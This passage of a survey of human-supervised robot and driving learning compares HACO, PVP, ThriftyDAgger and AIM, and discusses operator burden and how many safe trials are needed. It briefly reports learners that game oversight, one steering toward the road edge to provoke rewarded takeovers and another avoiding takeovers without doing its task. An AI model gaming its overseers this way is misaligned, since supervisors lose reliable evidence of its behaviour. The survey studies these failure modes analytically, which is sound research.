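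This took little human time because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the Pong learner had mostly stopped attempting them, ρ was about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges, a learner might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per observation, it would take two and a half years without a break.

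A better learner therefore increases the human time needed to train a blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps after practising in simulation, so that the human sees more of them per hour.

Recent work on robots also tries to automate the operator. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a software agent decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, and it learns alongside the robot's policy. A human can still take over as a last resort, but will rarely have anything to do. In the driving studies of Nkusi and colleagues, people who had seen only flawless driving mostly reacted late.

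### Driving lessons without a task reward

Li and colleagues' system, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), trains a learner to drive a simulated car from takeovers and corrections alone, with no reward for reaching its destination. It fits a proxy value function that rates the operator's actions above the learner actions they replaced. HACO then trains the learner to choose actions with a high proxy value, vary its behaviour where the operator allows it, and avoid takeovers.

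The takeover penalty depends on how much the two drivers disagree. HACO treats steering and acceleration as the two coordinates of an arrow and computes

1 − cos(angle between the learner's arrow and the operator's).

The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It applies only at the first step of a takeover. If the operator reacts late and the learner has already begun to correct its mistake, the arrows point in similar directions and the penalty is small.

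Both the penalty and its form mattered. With a constant penalty of 1 per takeover, the learner stayed at its starting point. Without any penalty, it drove straight towards the edge of the road, because this made the operator take over and supply highly rated actions. Neither version reached its destination in any test drive.

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), introduced by Peng and colleagues in 2023, is simpler. It trains the value of each operator action towards +1 and the value of each overridden learner action towards −1. At every recorded step, it also pulls the value towards γ times the best value available at the next step. As written, this last rule also gives a high value to the drift before a takeover. Q-OIL's two critics are meant to prevent this, but PVP worked well without them in its own tests.

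The table shows results from both papers. All the tests used the MetaDrive simulator, and people acted as operators. SAC and TD3 are ordinary reinforcement learning methods that learn from a task reward, without an operator.

| Paper and method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
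| 2022: HG-DAgger | 50,000 | – | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| 2022: SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| 2022: human driver | – | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |
| 2023: PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 2023: HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| 2023: TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| 2023: human driver | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |

HG-DAgger's operators kept the number of training crashes nearly as low as HACO's, but the learner crashed more than twice per test drive and rarely reached its destination. HACO and PVP produced useful learners, though these still crashed more than twice as often per drive as the human drivers in the same papers.

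Li and colleagues describe HACO's training as two orders of magnitude safer than reinforcement learning, mostly because it was much shorter. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 crashes and SAC 2.8, while PVP had 1.9 and TD3 1.7. TD3's average includes a long period when the learner was already competent, so the operators probably did prevent many early crashes. But human help improved safety in these experiments mainly by reducing how much practice the learner needed. HACO still crashed roughly every 100 seconds during about 50 minutes of training, a rate that would be unacceptable in a real car.

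HACO's success rate was 83% in the first paper and 14% in the second. The operators used a steering wheel in the first and a keyboard in the second, and the second figure comes from fewer repetitions, so it's hard to say how well the method works in general. Operators usually slowed the car down to rescue it, and HACO's learners picked up this caution, so they drove slowly and gave way too often at intersections.

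The learner's driving partly determined how stressful it was to supervise. Peng and colleagues asked operators to rate stress on a scale where 5 was the most relaxed, and PVP scored 4.7 while HACO scored 2.3. HACO's learner chose its actions partly at random, which made the car jitter. When Peng and colleagues added this kind of randomness to PVP in the CARLA simulator, operators had to supply 12,300 steps instead of 6,600, and success fell from 73% to 20%. The operators said the car swerved so often that they struggled to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road.

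*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) applies PVP to real-world driving. Its method learns a distribution of proxy values instead of a single average, and the paper reports safe and robust learning within practical training times. PVP assumes that the operator pays attention throughout, which matters much more in a real car than in MetaDrive.

### Letting the machine ask for help

With a robot-gated method, the operator does not have to watch the robot constantly. EnsembleDAgger requests help when its networks' predictions differ, but the predictions may agree in a familiar but difficult situation. For example, a robot may have seen a ring just above a cylinder hundreds of times and still be likely to jam the ring.

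ThriftyDAgger therefore computes two scores. Novelty is the variance of the actions proposed by five networks. Risk is

1 − Q_G(s, a),

where Q_G estimates the chance that the learner will reach the goal from here, with a discount for slow success. The robot calls the operator if either score is above its threshold. It takes control back only when its own proposed action is close to the operator's and the risk is below the median of past states. This stricter condition avoids rapid switching back and forth.

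The operator sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that 1% of previously visited states exceed. Either score can trigger a request on its own, so the total can approach 2%. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The survey *Physical AI* notes that such a method works only as well as its two estimates.

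On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger's. ThriftyDAgger was less reliable during training, succeeding in 76 of 86 attempts, while HG-DAgger succeeded in all 83. It also collected about 4,150 operator steps beyond the initial demonstrations, 2.4 times as many as HG-DAgger, so its learner's advantage may be due more to the extra data than to better timing. On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again collected more data but did slightly worse, with 52 successes to HG-DAgger's 56.

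### What counts as work for the operator

Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions per attempt, L is the time lost in switching attention and I is the length of an intervention, both measured in steps. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 operator steps per successful attempt, and HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 interventions and 20.3 steps.

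| Cost of switching, L | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 44 | 20 |
| 20 steps | 61 | 50 |
| 50 steps | 88 | 95 |

By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the operator less only if each switch counts as more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the 97 steps that HG-DAgger's robot carried out by itself, which the operator also had to watch. If those were counted, ThriftyDAgger would be less of a burden no matter how much weight each switch was given.

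Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a memory card game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing. The study included two older robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger triggers an intervention when it predicts that the operator would act differently from the robot, and LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger to make interventions longer and less frequent.

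| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Time spent steering | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 365 s | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 415 s | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 448 s | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 533 s | – |

Participants reported more mental effort and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game. HG-DAgger also occupied them for the whole session, about 793 seconds, not only while they steered.

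These results suit workplaces where a robot in trouble can wait for help, but not a car heading for a wall, which needs help immediately. When several robots needed help, they joined a queue, and each one spent an average of 26 steps idle under ThriftyDAgger.

### A comparison with human-gated takeover

Cai and colleagues compared the two approaches again in 2025, using their robot-gated Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM). AIM starts with two drives in which the expert decides when to take over. It learns from these drives a score that is high where the learner's action differs from the expert's, and it requests help when the score is among the top 5% for states the learner has visited. Reinforcement learning also spreads the score to earlier steps, so the car can request help before it makes the mistake.

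Each method in the MetaDrive test could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every training step counted toward this limit for human-gated methods, because the expert had to watch, but only the steps after a request counted for robot-gated methods.

| Method | Who decides | Expert's attention | Total driving | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | expert | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 61% |
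| PVP | expert | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | robot | 2,000 steps | 3,600 steps | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 2,000 steps | 9,500 steps | 58% |
| AIM | robot | 1,900 steps | 7,700 steps | 82% |

AIM made much better use of the expert's time, but it did so by driving about 5,800 steps with nobody watching. This is fine in a simulator, but on a road it gives up the protection of human-gated takeover. In a separate comparison by total driving, PVP's learner agreed with the expert in dangerous situations about as well as AIM's after 5,000 steps. AIM therefore saves the expert's attention, with no clear gain per kilometre driven.

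The expert in these tests was a trained network that took over consistently, responded instantly and never got tired. HG-DAgger reached 61% with this expert, far above the 4 to 5% it reached with human operators in the same simulator, though the experiments also differed in other details. Cai and colleagues list the lack of human tests as a limitation.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model of task progress to decide when a robot should ask for help, which could avoid setting new thresholds for every task. It compares this method with other robot-gated methods and with failure detectors, so the 2021 study with ten people is still the more direct evidence of how operators experience the two approaches.

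### Why fewer takeovers can be bad news

Suppose a learner makes 20 dangerous errors per hour and the operator corrects 18 of them. A month later, the log records only 9 takeovers per hour.

| What changed | Dangerous errors | Takeovers | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner improved | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| The operator trusts it more and waits | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| The operator's attention lapsed | 20 | 9 | 11 |

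The takeover count is the same in all three cases. In the first, the road has become safer. In the other two, the number of uncorrected errors has risen from 2 to 11, and whether they end in accidents depends on luck and the learner's ability to recover. The learner may also have learned to avoid takeovers without doing its task, as the hovering spacecraft did. HACO's motionless car never reached its destination, and it had 0.42 crashes per test drive, about half as many as the full method.

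An operator who steps in less often can also make the learner worse. In a test they ran only once, Li and colleagues asked an operator to take over less often but for longer, and HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 40%.

In robot-gated methods, the number of interventions can be an even weaker measure of the learner's progress. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds at percentiles of past scores, so it requests help in roughly the share of states that the budget allows, and it may do so about as often even as the learner improves.

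Telling the explanations apart requires measuring how many errors the operator misses. One way is to plant known failures in a simulator, and another is to have a second person review a sample of the recordings. Nine takeovers per hour suggest about 10 errors if the operator catches 9 out of 10, but about 20 if the operator catches slightly fewer than half. Questionnaires help separate trust from inattention. *BlenDAgger*, for instance, asked 14 people with little or no robot experience whether they had known when the robot needed correction and whether they had been willing to intervene.

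### How many safe trials are enough

Tests of the learner alone have a problem of their own, which is that serious failures may be rare. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean record of n trials therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence.

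| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 20 successes in 20 attempts on the ring task, with an operator ready to help, are thus compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. The same rule applies to distance. If HG-DAgger's collision-free drives on the real test car totalled about a kilometre, the true rate could still be as high as three collisions per kilometre. Showing that a car fails in fewer than one drive in 10,000 would take 30,000 drives without a failure, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

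Supervised drives can't simply be added to this total, because nobody knows what the learner would have done if the operator hadn't taken over. A cautious tester could count every takeover as a failure, but would still miss the errors the operator tolerated or overlooked.

The trials also have to be independent, and the learner has to stay the same. A thousand laps of one empty track are weak evidence of how the learner will drive on a crowded street. Retraining produces a new learner with no record, although it will usually behave mostly like the old one. In Road Runner, the blocker's early record was good because the learner hadn't yet found the corner where the blocker failed.
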